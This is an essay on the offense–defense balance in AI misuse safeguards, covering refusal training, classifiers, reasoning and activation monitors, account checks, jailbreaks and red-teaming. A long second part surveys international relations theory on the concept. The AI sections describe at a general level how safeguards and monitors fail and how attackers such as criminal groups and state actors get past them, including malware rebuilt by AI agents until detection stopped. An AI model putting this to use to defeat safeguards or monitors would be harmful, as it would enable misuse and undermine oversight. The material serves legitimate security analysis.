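# Is the offense–defense balance in AI model safeguards shifting toward attackers?

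## How AI models are protected against misuse, and who attacks them

AI developers use safeguards to keep people from getting dangerous help from their models, such as help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Attackers look for ways past these safeguards. The offense–defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend. Scholars of international relations first applied the idea to war between states. If the balance is shifting toward attackers, developers can rely less on a model's refusals, and they face a harder decision each time they release a more capable model.

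Misuse becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evidence on biology is older and more modest. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is still far short of making a weapon. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terror attack as a credible concern. *Introducing the AI Security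 Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit model tester FAR.AI, argues that for the most dangerous capabilities, safeguards are the main barrier between the knowledge and someone who wants to misuse it.

### The layers of safeguards

Leading developers layer several safeguards, an approach they call defense in depth. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the International AI Safety Report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and the next slice covers some of them.

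Two hypothetical users help illustrate the layers. One maintains widely used open-source software and asks a model to find security flaws in it and show whether the worst one is exploitable. The other wants to break into companies that run the same software and asks for a working attack on it.

The first layer is in the model itself. In refusal training, people or other AI models rate a model's answers, and the developer uses those ratings to train it to decline harmful requests. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defense, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. A well-trained model helps the maintainer and refuses an intruder who states the purpose openly, but it has more difficulty when the intruder claims to be the maintainer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) attributes this weakness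 to the model having to infer the circumstances of a request from text written by the user, who may be lying. Training has still improved this layer considerably. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

The second layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that flag or block harmful inputs or outputs. An input classifier checks the request and an output classifier checks the answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now uses a classifier that checks the two together, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be plainly harmful when read with the question. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company writes rules about what it allows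 and generates artificial training examples from them. Under those rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Developers choose where to set the threshold, and their choice seriously affects people like the maintainer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Building a chain of exploits is harmful. Searching for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, since defenders and attackers both do it. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block both kinds, along with some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. They therefore block the maintainer's request as well as the intruder's. Anthropic said at the model's launch in June 2026 that flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude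 Opus 4.8, and that users were notified. Blocking or refusing legitimate requests is known as over-refusal, and it is among the main drawbacks of safeguards.

Some developers add monitors that read the model's reasoning, the intermediate text that many current models produce before they answer. They hope this will expose disguised requests, since the model may reason about breaking into other people's machines when it answers the intruder, but about repairing the flaw when it answers the maintainer. FAR.AI counts these monitors among the safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI describes its own, for Astra, chiefly as a check on unauthorized actions by the model rather than on misuse. The monitors also depend on the written reasoning being informative, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

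Another kind of monitor reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe. If *h* is the list of activations at some step, the probe computes a weighted sum *w·h + b* and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold. The developer finds the weights *w* and the offset *b* from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Since the model has already computed *h*, the probe adds very little computation, and Anthropic can run one on all traffic. A flag sends the exchange to a second check, which combines the probe with a classifier and takes more computation. Because the flag doesn't block anything by itself, the first stage can be oversensitive. If the probe flags both the maintainer and the intruder, the maintainer may still pass the second check.

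The safeguards described so far depend on the content of a conversation. Account-level checks also consider who the user is and what else the user has done. OpenAI's models refuse a broader range of cyber assistance to accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that stretch over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators trace suspicious activity to an actor where they can and ban the accounts involved. Account-level checks also let Anthropic give vetted cyberdefenders Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. This separates the two imaginary users even when they write identical words, because the maintainer can apply for vetted access, while the intruder would have to fake or steal an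 identity to get it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases involving grant applications for virus research. In May 2026, a biological classifier blocked a request for help with an application for a project at a military research institute that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In the other case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge would also help someone strengthen it. The account itself looked suspicious, because it had a randomly generated email address and belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic concluded that in such highly technical fields a classifier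 cannot allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones, and that only programs for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

Bans have their own limits. After Anthropic removed the accounts behind the chikungunya request, the operator was back within days.

### Jailbreaks, and why reusable ones matter most

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define jailbreaks that work through the prompt. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, changes it into another prompt *T(P)*, and receives the response *R = M(T(P))*. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that *R* fulfils the malicious intent of *P*. The judge compares the response with the original request because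 the altered prompt may look nothing like it. A vague or useless answer therefore does not count as a success, even if the model did not refuse.

A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Suppose a project needs answers to *n* questions and each one-off jailbreak takes effort *c* to find. The attacker then spends *n × c* in total, and every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account. Finding a universal jailbreak takes effort *u* once, so it is easier whenever *u* is less than *n × c*. This is more likely in a serious weapons project or intrusion, which involves a great many questions. The finder can also share the jailbreak with people who would never have found it themselves.

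This is why Anthropic rates most narrow jailbreaks, even harmful ones, as low to moderate in severity and is most concerned about universal ones. Breadth is one of four criteria in the severity scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The other three are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it.

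Testers do not agree on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, set a stricter test, requiring answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give. UK AISI looks for reliable answers across a range of malicious requests, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in a model therefore means different things depending on who makes it.

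Developers search for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be the company's own staff, automated systems, outside specialists, government testers or members of the public working for a bounty. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, outside testers had not yet found one in it, although UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Its stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The cost of breaking current models varies enormously between models.

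### Closed and open-weight models

All of these layers depend on the developer running the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's service, and the company can monitor the traffic, retrain a classifier or ban an account. Attackers who use the service this way have what security researchers call black-box access, which means they can do little more than try prompts and study the replies.

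Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which gives users white-box access, meaning they can inspect and change the model itself. UK AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals that training put in, and that users can switch off additional monitors. The developer cannot patch weaknesses in downloaded copies because they are on other people's machines. One safeguard that remains in downloaded copies is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists separately from training a model's behavior. UK AISI has seen early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning some harmful skills while it retains benign ones, but how targeted and effective filtering can be remains unclear.

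Some companies offer intermediate forms of access, letting customers train a hosted model further or use it through interfaces that lack certain safeguards. UK AISI warns that both can create new weaknesses.

### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ in skill, budget and patience, which do not always go together. The least skilled are lone amateurs, who may type a harmful request in plain words. Refusal training and classifiers catch these requests most easily, and Anthropic takes open malice as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. An amateur is unlikely to develop a new universal jailbreak, but can copy a published one or take the same request to another company's model. FAR.AI expects most refused attackers to do the latter.

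Criminals with a financial motive have more skill and a reason to persist. Anthropic's investigators tracked several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. During their intrusions, these affiliates stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. Attackers can evidently use more AI than they could pay for themselves.

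State-backed groups have the most resources of any attackers. One actor that Anthropic tracked, whose activity matches public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, including government ministries and defense companies. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it, until the detections stopped. Much state work also goes through people who would not look like attackers. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the account did not affect the system already in use.

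Anthropic thinks AI has narrowed the gap between individuals and well-resourced services so much that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. That may be right, but its cases include only operations it caught and found notable. Nearly all of them also involved models below its most heavily guarded class, so they are better evidence of who attempts misuse than of how well the strongest safeguards work.

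### Two senses of "refusal-based defense"

People use the phrase "refusal-based defense" narrowly to mean that the model itself declines because of its training, or broadly to mean that any layer blocks the answer, whether the model, a classifier, a monitor or a check on the account. Filtering the training data fits neither meaning, since it keeps the model from learning the information in the first place.

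In Anthropic's tests of its first generation of classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its built-in training, and 4.4% of the time once the classifiers were added. These results would count as a failure of refusal in the narrow sense but a fair success in the broad sense.

Added layers can't be assumed to fail independently, though. If two layers each miss a tenth of attacks, together they miss one in a hundred only when their failures are unrelated. If both miss the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing. Anthropic found that its probes and classifiers each catch things the other misses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests more overlap, as its title indicates. To the extent that its finding holds for the monitors on leading models, the broad defense is stronger than the narrow one by less than the number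 of layers would suggest.

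## The offense–defense balance in international relations theory

In international relations, the offense–defense balance helps explain why states that want only security still arm against one another and sometimes go to war. Robert Jervis gave the idea its most influential form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). George Quester had already traced how attackers and defenders fared through history in *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977). In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), James Fearon calls Quester's book pioneering but finds that Quester generates hypotheses more than he tests them.

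### The security dilemma

Jervis starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce their promises. Even a state content with its borders must worry that its neighbor's leaders or ambitions will change, so it arms. Within a country, people can usually protect themselves without alarming anyone but criminals, for example by putting bars on their windows. Among states, many of the measures that make one safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma.

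Jervis uses the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany therefore had reason to fear it, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

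The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether attack or defense is easier. In Jervis's usage, offense has the advantage when a state can destroy the other side's army and take its territory more easily than it can protect its own. Which side has the advantage depends largely on geography and technology. Oceans, rivers and mountains slow attackers and expose them while they cross. Russia imitated such barriers by building its railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder for an invader to supply its army. The spread of firearms in the late fifteenth century helped attackers against old fortresses, while trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage in the First World War.

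The other variable is distinguishability, meaning whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can buy purely defensive forces and become safer without threatening anyone. It also gets some warning of an attack, because a neighbor planning one must first acquire offensive weapons. States satisfied with their borders can also agree to ban the weapons that mainly help attackers.

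Few weapons are clearly offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, thought the classification depended on which end of the weapon one was facing. Even weapons that seem purely defensive, such as antiaircraft missiles, which have to wait for enemy planes to arrive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Jervis still thinks comparisons are possible. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbor's land. He also argues that in 1940 France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, while Germany would have needed them to break through the French lines even if France had none.

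Even a clearly defensive purchase is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Hitler, for example, built a line of forts, and a secure western border would have freed him to act in Central Europe. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) explains that offensive realists consider it hopeless to infer intentions from military posture, because aggressors have good reason to hide theirs.

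### Jervis's four combinations

Of the four combinations of these two variables, the most dangerous is an offensive advantage with offensive and defensive forces that look alike. Peaceful states then have to acquire the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. Jervis knows of no case that fits completely, but Europe before 1914 comes close. Its leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. They raced to arm and, once war seemed likely, to mobilize.

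When offensive and defensive forces look alike but defense has the advantage, the security dilemma is milder. Jervis thinks most periods of history were like this. Fortifications made attack difficult, but states usually supplemented them with armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack. Because defense was easier, a state that armed increased its own security more than it reduced its neighbors', and peaceful states had a fair chance of finding policies acceptable to all of them.

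Jervis has to invent a case in which offense has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces can be told apart, and it depends on the logic of nuclear deterrence. Neither of two nuclear powers can shield its cities, so each relies on being able to retaliate. Submarine-launched missiles serve this purpose well. Jervis counts them as defensive because in the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. He counts anti-submarine weapons as offensive because a state that could destroy the other's submarines could attack without fearing retaliation. If these weapons became very effective, aggression would be possible, but a peaceful state could show its intentions by not building them.

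If the submarines can instead stay hidden, defense has the advantage and forces remain distinguishable. This is the safest combination, as long as neither side takes the idea of a limited nuclear war seriously. Jervis argues that Europe would have been just as safe in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the available technology. Germany and France could both have made their borders nearly impregnable, and nobody would have gained by striking first in a crisis. Europe before the First World War is therefore an example of the worst combination only when judged by its leaders' beliefs, since their weapons fit the safest one.

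### Defining the balance

Jervis has two questions in mind when he says that attack is "easier." The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to wait.

Other writers define the balance differently. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, list several versions, including the ease of conquering territory, weapon characteristics that favor one side, and the relative resources an attacker needs to overcome the defense. Stephen Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, accepts as a measure either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor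 needs for a given chance of success. Fearon compares what a state can expect from attacking with what it can expect from defending.

These definitions can give opposite answers about the same two states. Suppose two neighbors, Arvia and Boria, each keep $10 billion worth of bombers parked in the open. Either could protect its bombers with concrete shelters for $1 billion, and the other would have to spend several billion more on bombers to overcome the shelters. Defense has a clear advantage in terms of spending. But neither state has built shelters yet, so whichever strikes first will destroy the other's bombers on the ground. This gives offense the advantage in timing, and a crisis between them could easily end in war.

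Critics took this sort of confusion as a reason to reject the theory. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Larger values favor defense.

Suppose Boria spends $10 billion defending its border, and Arvia would need to spend $30 billion to take territory. The balance is 3. New equipment for crossing rivers then lowers Arvia's cost to $15 billion, and the balance falls to 1.5. The balance has shifted toward offense but still favors defense, because Arvia must outspend Boria to take territory.

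We can't tell from the ratio who would win. If Arvia can afford $40 billion, it can take territory from Boria both before and after the change, because it is rich. The change raises the price of Boria's safety. Assuming the ratio is the same at every level of spending, Boria could have put itself out of Arvia's reach for a little over $13 billion before the new equipment, and needs almost $27 billion afterward. Whether a state can afford such a price depends on its total resources, which the ratio keeps separate from the offense–defense balance.

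Military skill is harder to separate, so Glaser and Kaufmann assume optimality, meaning that both sides use the best strategies and forces available to them. The unprotected bombers then don't count as an offensive advantage, because competent states would have built the shelters. Fearon gives the example of tanks, which many writers say favored offense in the 1930s, when Germany worked out how to use them before its rivals did. In the later standoff between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, both sides had tanks and knew how to use them, and analysts often concluded that defense had the advantage. If so, Germany's early victories reflected a change in the balance of power between particular states, and tanks themselves may have done little to favor attackers.

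However, leaders act on the doctrines they hold, including bad ones, and a balance calculated for optimal armies would not have predicted the offensives of 1914. Fearon therefore thinks analysts should assume the best responses to a technology when assessing it, but look at states' actual doctrines and beliefs when predicting behavior.

Scholars also disagree about which factors belong in the balance. On the narrow view, technology determines it, perhaps together with geography. Glaser and Kaufmann take a broader view that also includes the size of forces, nationalism, and how much conquered resources help the conqueror make further conquests. Nationalism matters because people tend to fight harder for their own country than for someone else's. With so many local factors, the balance differs from one pair of states to the next. Bressler and colleagues point out that for centuries offense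 was easier between France and Germany than between France and Britain, which are separated by the English Channel.

Van Evera's list is broader still and includes diplomacy, such as defensive alliances and the willingness of outside powers to help a victim. This makes his measure more realistic, since an attacker has to reckon with the victim's allies. But Fearon objects that including diplomacy makes the theory nearly tautological, because states that conduct defensive diplomacy are often those that don't want war. His criticism is persuasive if the balance is supposed to explain why wars happen, but less so if the aim is only to estimate how hard a particular attack would be. Scholars also disagree about whether either list allows the balance to be measured reliably.

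### What the theory predicts about arms races and war

Jervis links the spending question to arms races. Suppose Arvia adds $10 billion to its forces, and either state can offset each dollar of the other's with 50 cents. Boria responds with $5 billion, Arvia answers with $2.5 billion, and the responses shrink until the two have added about $20 billion in total. If offsetting a dollar instead costs $1.20, Boria responds with $12 billion and Arvia with $14.4 billion, and the race continues until one state can no longer pay.

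Who strikes first matters more in a crisis. If striking first gives a large advantage, each side fears that the other will do it and knows that the other has the same fear. A state may then attack even though it would prefer peace. When defense is easier, a frightened state can prepare its defenses and wait.

Van Evera extends these arguments by identifying ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. Some are direct, because aggressors see easy gains and insecure states try to seize more defensible borders. Others work through diplomacy. States keep their military plans more secret, so their rivals misjudge them. They bargain harder, trust agreements less, and more often present others with a fait accompli, which leaves neither side an easy way to back down. States also respond to easy conquest by adopting more offensive doctrines, which makes conquest easier still.

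To illustrate the danger of first strikes, he supposes that a surprise attack turns a one-to-two disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, the attack has achieved little. If it requires only one and a half to one, a state that was open to conquest can now conquer its rival. For the same reason, easier conquest encourages preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows too strong.

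Van Evera thinks attacking is almost never easier than defending, and uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. He finds that beliefs about the balance have had larger effects than the balance itself, and that leaders have imagined an offensive advantage more often than they have had one. His evidence comes from case studies of Europe since 1789, the United States over the same period, and ancient China. The three cases support the theory as he frames it, with diplomacy counted as part of the balance.

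### Why easy conquest may not mean more war

Fearon doubts that an offensive advantage only makes war more likely. When conquest is easy, a war is more likely to end in total victory or defeat and less likely to end in stalemate. A leader who attacks could therefore lose the capital and the regime, when the same attack might have risked only a few border towns if defense had the advantage. This risk may make even a greedy ruler hesitate.

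He gives a numerical example in which a state's utility is the square root of the share of territory it controls. This makes the state risk averse, so it cares more about keeping its last tenth of the territory than about gaining another tenth when it already controls most of it. If war is equally likely to win the state all the territory or leave it with none, its expected utility is 0.5, the same as from holding a quarter of the territory for certain. Two such states would both prefer peace to war under any division that gives each more than a quarter. If a stalemate that splits the territory evenly is as likely as victory or defeat, the expected utility of war rises to about 0.57, equivalent to a certain 32% of the territory. Because war is now less risky, each state demands more in a settlement. Fewer settlements are then acceptable to both, which makes war more likely in this example.

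Fearon also compares two periods of European history, 1648 to 1789 and 1815 to 1913. Great powers fought one another in 20 wars in the first period, about 0.14 a year, and in only four in the second, about 0.04 a year. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in the first period and less than ten months in the second. Fearon takes long wars of attrition as a sign that defense has the advantage and short, decisive wars as a sign that offense does. On that reading, war was more common when defense had the advantage, which is the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera would predict.

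This evidence is suggestive, but the two periods differ in too many ways to settle the matter, and Fearon also reports evidence on the other side. Great powers have not fought a major war against each other since nuclear weapons made conquering one another nearly impossible. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in one standard dataset, 88% were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, as one would expect if distance protects defenders. Fearon also accepts that the advantage of striking first can encourage war even when the fear of total defeat discourages it. Van Evera grants that Fearon's logic seems sound, but replies that very few leaders in history have argued for caution because offense was strong. That is a fair challenge to Fearon's explanation, although it doesn't explain why the nineteenth century was peaceful.

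Bressler and colleagues instead question whether an offensive advantage always leaves states worse off. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. An attacker with forces *a* defeats a defender with forces *d* with probability *ma/(ma + d)*, where *m* measures offensive advantage. When *m* is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance of winning. If an even chance counts as enough to take territory, this is a balance of 3 in Glaser and Kaufmann's terms.

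While offensive advantage, *m*, is low, the states can keep the peace with few arms. As *m* rises, each has to spend more to deter the other, which reduces welfare by leaving less to consume or invest. Eventually no affordable level of arms is enough, and the states fight. Once *m* passes 1, however, further increases make them better off, because extra forces now matter less than being the attacker. With equal forces and *m* at 1, an attacker who adds 10% to its forces raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52.4%. With *m* at 9, the same addition raises it only from 90% to 90.8%. States therefore spend less on arms. In a version of the model that treats war as a series of operations, wars also end sooner. Welfare is thus U-shaped as offensive advantage grows, but the states are still best off when defense has a large advantage.

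Bressler and colleagues use Japan as one of their historical examples. For more than a century after about 1467, warlords found it hard to conquer and hold large areas, and civil war dragged on. New military organization and technology then made conquest easier, and three successive leaders unified the country, which led to the long peace of the Edo period. But victory left the second of these leaders, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, with a huge and expensive army, which he sent to invade Korea in 1592. The war lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Bressler and colleagues cite it among the many wars whose planners expected a quick victory and got a long war of attrition.

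The U-shape also depends on several conditions. The states must care enough about the present that they don't put everything they have into arms. If they are perfectly patient, welfare stays flat once war becomes unavoidable. War must also not be so destructive that even certain victory would be worse than peace, which may be the case with nuclear weapons. Finally, welfare is the total for both states, so the winner's gains can outweigh the elimination of the loser. Much of that gain comes from the winner never having to arm again, because a two-state model leaves it with no rivals. A conqueror with other neighbors would have to keep arming, so the result is more plausible for the last war of a unification than for a war between two states among many.

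## Whether the balance can be measured at all

Critics of offense–defense theory have argued for decades that the balance can't be measured reliably, so theories about it can't be properly tested. The two camps have often talked past each other. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, noted that supporters wrote as if the theory were established, while critics seemed surprised that it still had advocates. When the two sides met to debate the theory at a Harvard conference in September 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that its lack of empirical support was reason enough to abandon it.

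### Competing definitions

Jack Levy's *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) was an influential early argument against the concept of an offense–defense balance. Earlier writers had used the term to mean the ease of taking territory, the number of attackers needed to beat a given number of defenders, the relative cost of offensive and defensive forces, or the advantage of striking first. A hypothesis that makes sense under one of these meanings may be false or empty under another. Levy also found that writers often disagreed about which side had the advantage in past periods. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical work.

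This makes tests of the theory less reliable. The First World War counts as evidence against the theory if a researcher judges the balance by how hard it was to take territory, but as evidence for it if the researcher judges by what leaders expected to gain from moving first.

Lynn-Jones suggests that scholars stop looking for a single balance. He treats offense–defense theory as several theories that all concern states' incentives to expand, but differ in what they measure and try to explain. There may be one balance for the whole world, others for particular regions, and others between pairs of states. This answers Levy well, but it means that evidence about first strikes no longer supports a claim about the cost of conquest, so supporters can't combine successes obtained under different definitions.

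The dispute continued after Van Evera and, separately, Glaser and Kaufmann published their definitions in 1998. *International Security* soon printed *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, by Davis, Finel and colleagues, which contains three critical letters and replies from Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann. Lynn-Jones summarizes the main complaints. Critics thought Van Evera had included so many factors in the balance that nobody could measure it. They accused Glaser and Kaufmann of confusing the balance with power and skill, and of ignoring interaction effects, meaning that what a weapon achieves depends on what the other side has.

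Glaser and Kaufmann largely answer the complaint about power and skill by using a cost ratio and assuming optimality. The complaint about interaction effects matters more in practice. Tanks are worth much more against an army without antitank guns than against one with plenty of them, so an analyst can't just add up a score for each weapon and has to work out how the two forces would fight each other.

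### Uncertain outcomes

The offense–defense balance is difficult to measure in war because outcomes also depend on surprise, morale, weather and luck. An attacker may win against the odds, and nobody can refight the same war to see what usually happens. Some critics conclude that outcomes are too uncertain to reveal the balance.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that measuring the balance is the same task as military net assessment, in which analysts estimate how their country's forces would fare against a particular opponent. An analyst can turn such estimates into a balance by holding the defender's forces fixed, increasing the attacker's until the attack is likely to succeed, and dividing the attacker's cost by the defender's. Suppose Boria defends its border with ten divisions, and its analysts estimate that Arvia would have a 50% chance of taking territory with twenty divisions and an 80% chance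 with thirty. If every division costs the same, the balance is 2 for an even chance of success and 3 for an 80% chance. The balance can therefore be measured even when the outcome is uncertain, but the analyst has to specify what chance of success the attacker wants.

The reply depends on net assessment being reliable, and Glaser and Kaufmann concede that there is little evidence on how well states do it. States have to make these estimates to plan their defenses, but they may make them badly. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, considers it a good planning factor for ground attacks on prepared positions, but points out that surprise, maneuver or better troops and equipment can outweigh it. Net assessment can probably distinguish a balance of 1 from a balance of 10, but it is much less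 likely to distinguish 2 from 3.

### Technology and how armies use it

Keir Lieber criticized the narrow, technological version of the theory in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000). Its supporters usually expect better mobility to help attackers and better firepower to help defenders. Lieber compared these expectations with the history of railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and found that the theory explained little about how wars went or why they began. Railroads, for example, let a defender shift reserves along its own tracks, while an invader left its railheads behind as it advanced. The theory predicts that railroads would favor attackers because they moved armies quickly.

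Lynn-Jones had defended the technological version five years earlier, in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995). He argued that the theory requires only a judgment about whether the available technology as a whole makes attack easier or harder relative to defense, so nobody has to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. Some critics say that defense always has the advantage, and he replied that the size of the advantage can still vary and that the theory concerns the effects of that variation. Both replies are sound, but they don't fully answer Lieber's objection that even the general effect of a technology is hard to predict from its characteristics.

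Stephen Biddle's *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001) argues that the balance depends less on technology than on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which forces fight. Defenders who spread their troops in depth and keep reserves for counterattacks are much harder to break through than defenders with identical weapons who put nearly everyone in a thin forward line. In March 1918, German troops broke through the British lines in France after more than three years of near-stalemate on the Western Front. Weapons had improved in those years, but German infantry had also learned to bypass strongpoints, and the British had too many men too far forward.

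This strengthens Fearon's case for predicting behavior from actual doctrines instead of assuming optimal ones. Biddle wants to keep the theory but repair it by including force employment.

Lieber's and Biddle's criticisms leave supporters to choose between a narrow balance, which is easier to measure but explains little, and a broader one, which should explain more but becomes harder to measure with each added factor.

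### What leaders believe

Van Evera found that leaders have often imagined an offensive advantage, so a researcher who wants to explain decisions for war might do better to study leaders' beliefs instead of the true balance. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, adds that how to measure such beliefs is unexamined.

Lynn-Jones accepts that a mistaken perception of the balance still affects behavior. But the true balance also matters, because it strongly influences what happens once fighting starts, as it did in 1914, and because nobody can call a belief mistaken without some estimate of the truth. The objection therefore undermines using the true balance to predict when states will attack much more than it undermines estimating the resources a successful attack would require.

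Another objection is that states manipulate the balance by choosing weapons and building fortifications that suit their strategies. The balance may then result from their aims as much as it causes their behavior. This also complicates explanations of war, but a researcher can still measure the resources needed to overcome a fortress without knowing why the defender built it.

### The balance between particular hackers and defenders

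Malone, a US Army major who wrote his thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought the balance would be easier to measure in computer networks. Tanks can attack or defend, but programmers write code for a particular purpose, and much of it has a price. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology at Cornell University, is more skeptical. In her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she points out that defenders need to know how to break into systems and often test their own by attacking them. States also break into each other's networks to gather intelligence for defense. The victim can easily mistake this for preparation for an attack, because both use the same techniques and differ only in the intruder's intent.

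Slayton attributes attackers' apparent advantage in cyberspace mostly to poor management by defenders and to attackers' often simpler goals, rather than to anything inherent. Many policymakers assume that attackers have the advantage, and they have some reason to, since large systems contain many flaws and an attacker may find one before the defender has repaired them all. But Slayton argues that good organization offsets much of this advantage. Software companies can check for common errors before release, and defenders can scan for flaws and install updates. Defenders also have complete access to their own systems, which attackers can enter in only a limited number of ways.

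In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the article behind the brief, Slayton therefore argues that a balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular skills and goals, not for cyberspace as a whole. A highly skilled intelligence agency, for example, may easily enter a badly run hospital's network but find a well-run bank's much harder. She also rejects definitions that consider only costs, and instead compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defense to the defender, minus its cost.

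This definition is useful because it includes motivation. An attack that costs $1 million is more likely if it would gain the attacker $100 million than if it would gain $100,000. But value is harder to observe than cost. Including it also changes what the balance means, since an attack can become more attractive without becoming easier. A cost ratio is the better measure of how much protection a defense provides, but Slayton's helps more in judging whether somebody will try to overcome it.

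### The Stuxnet attack, costed twice

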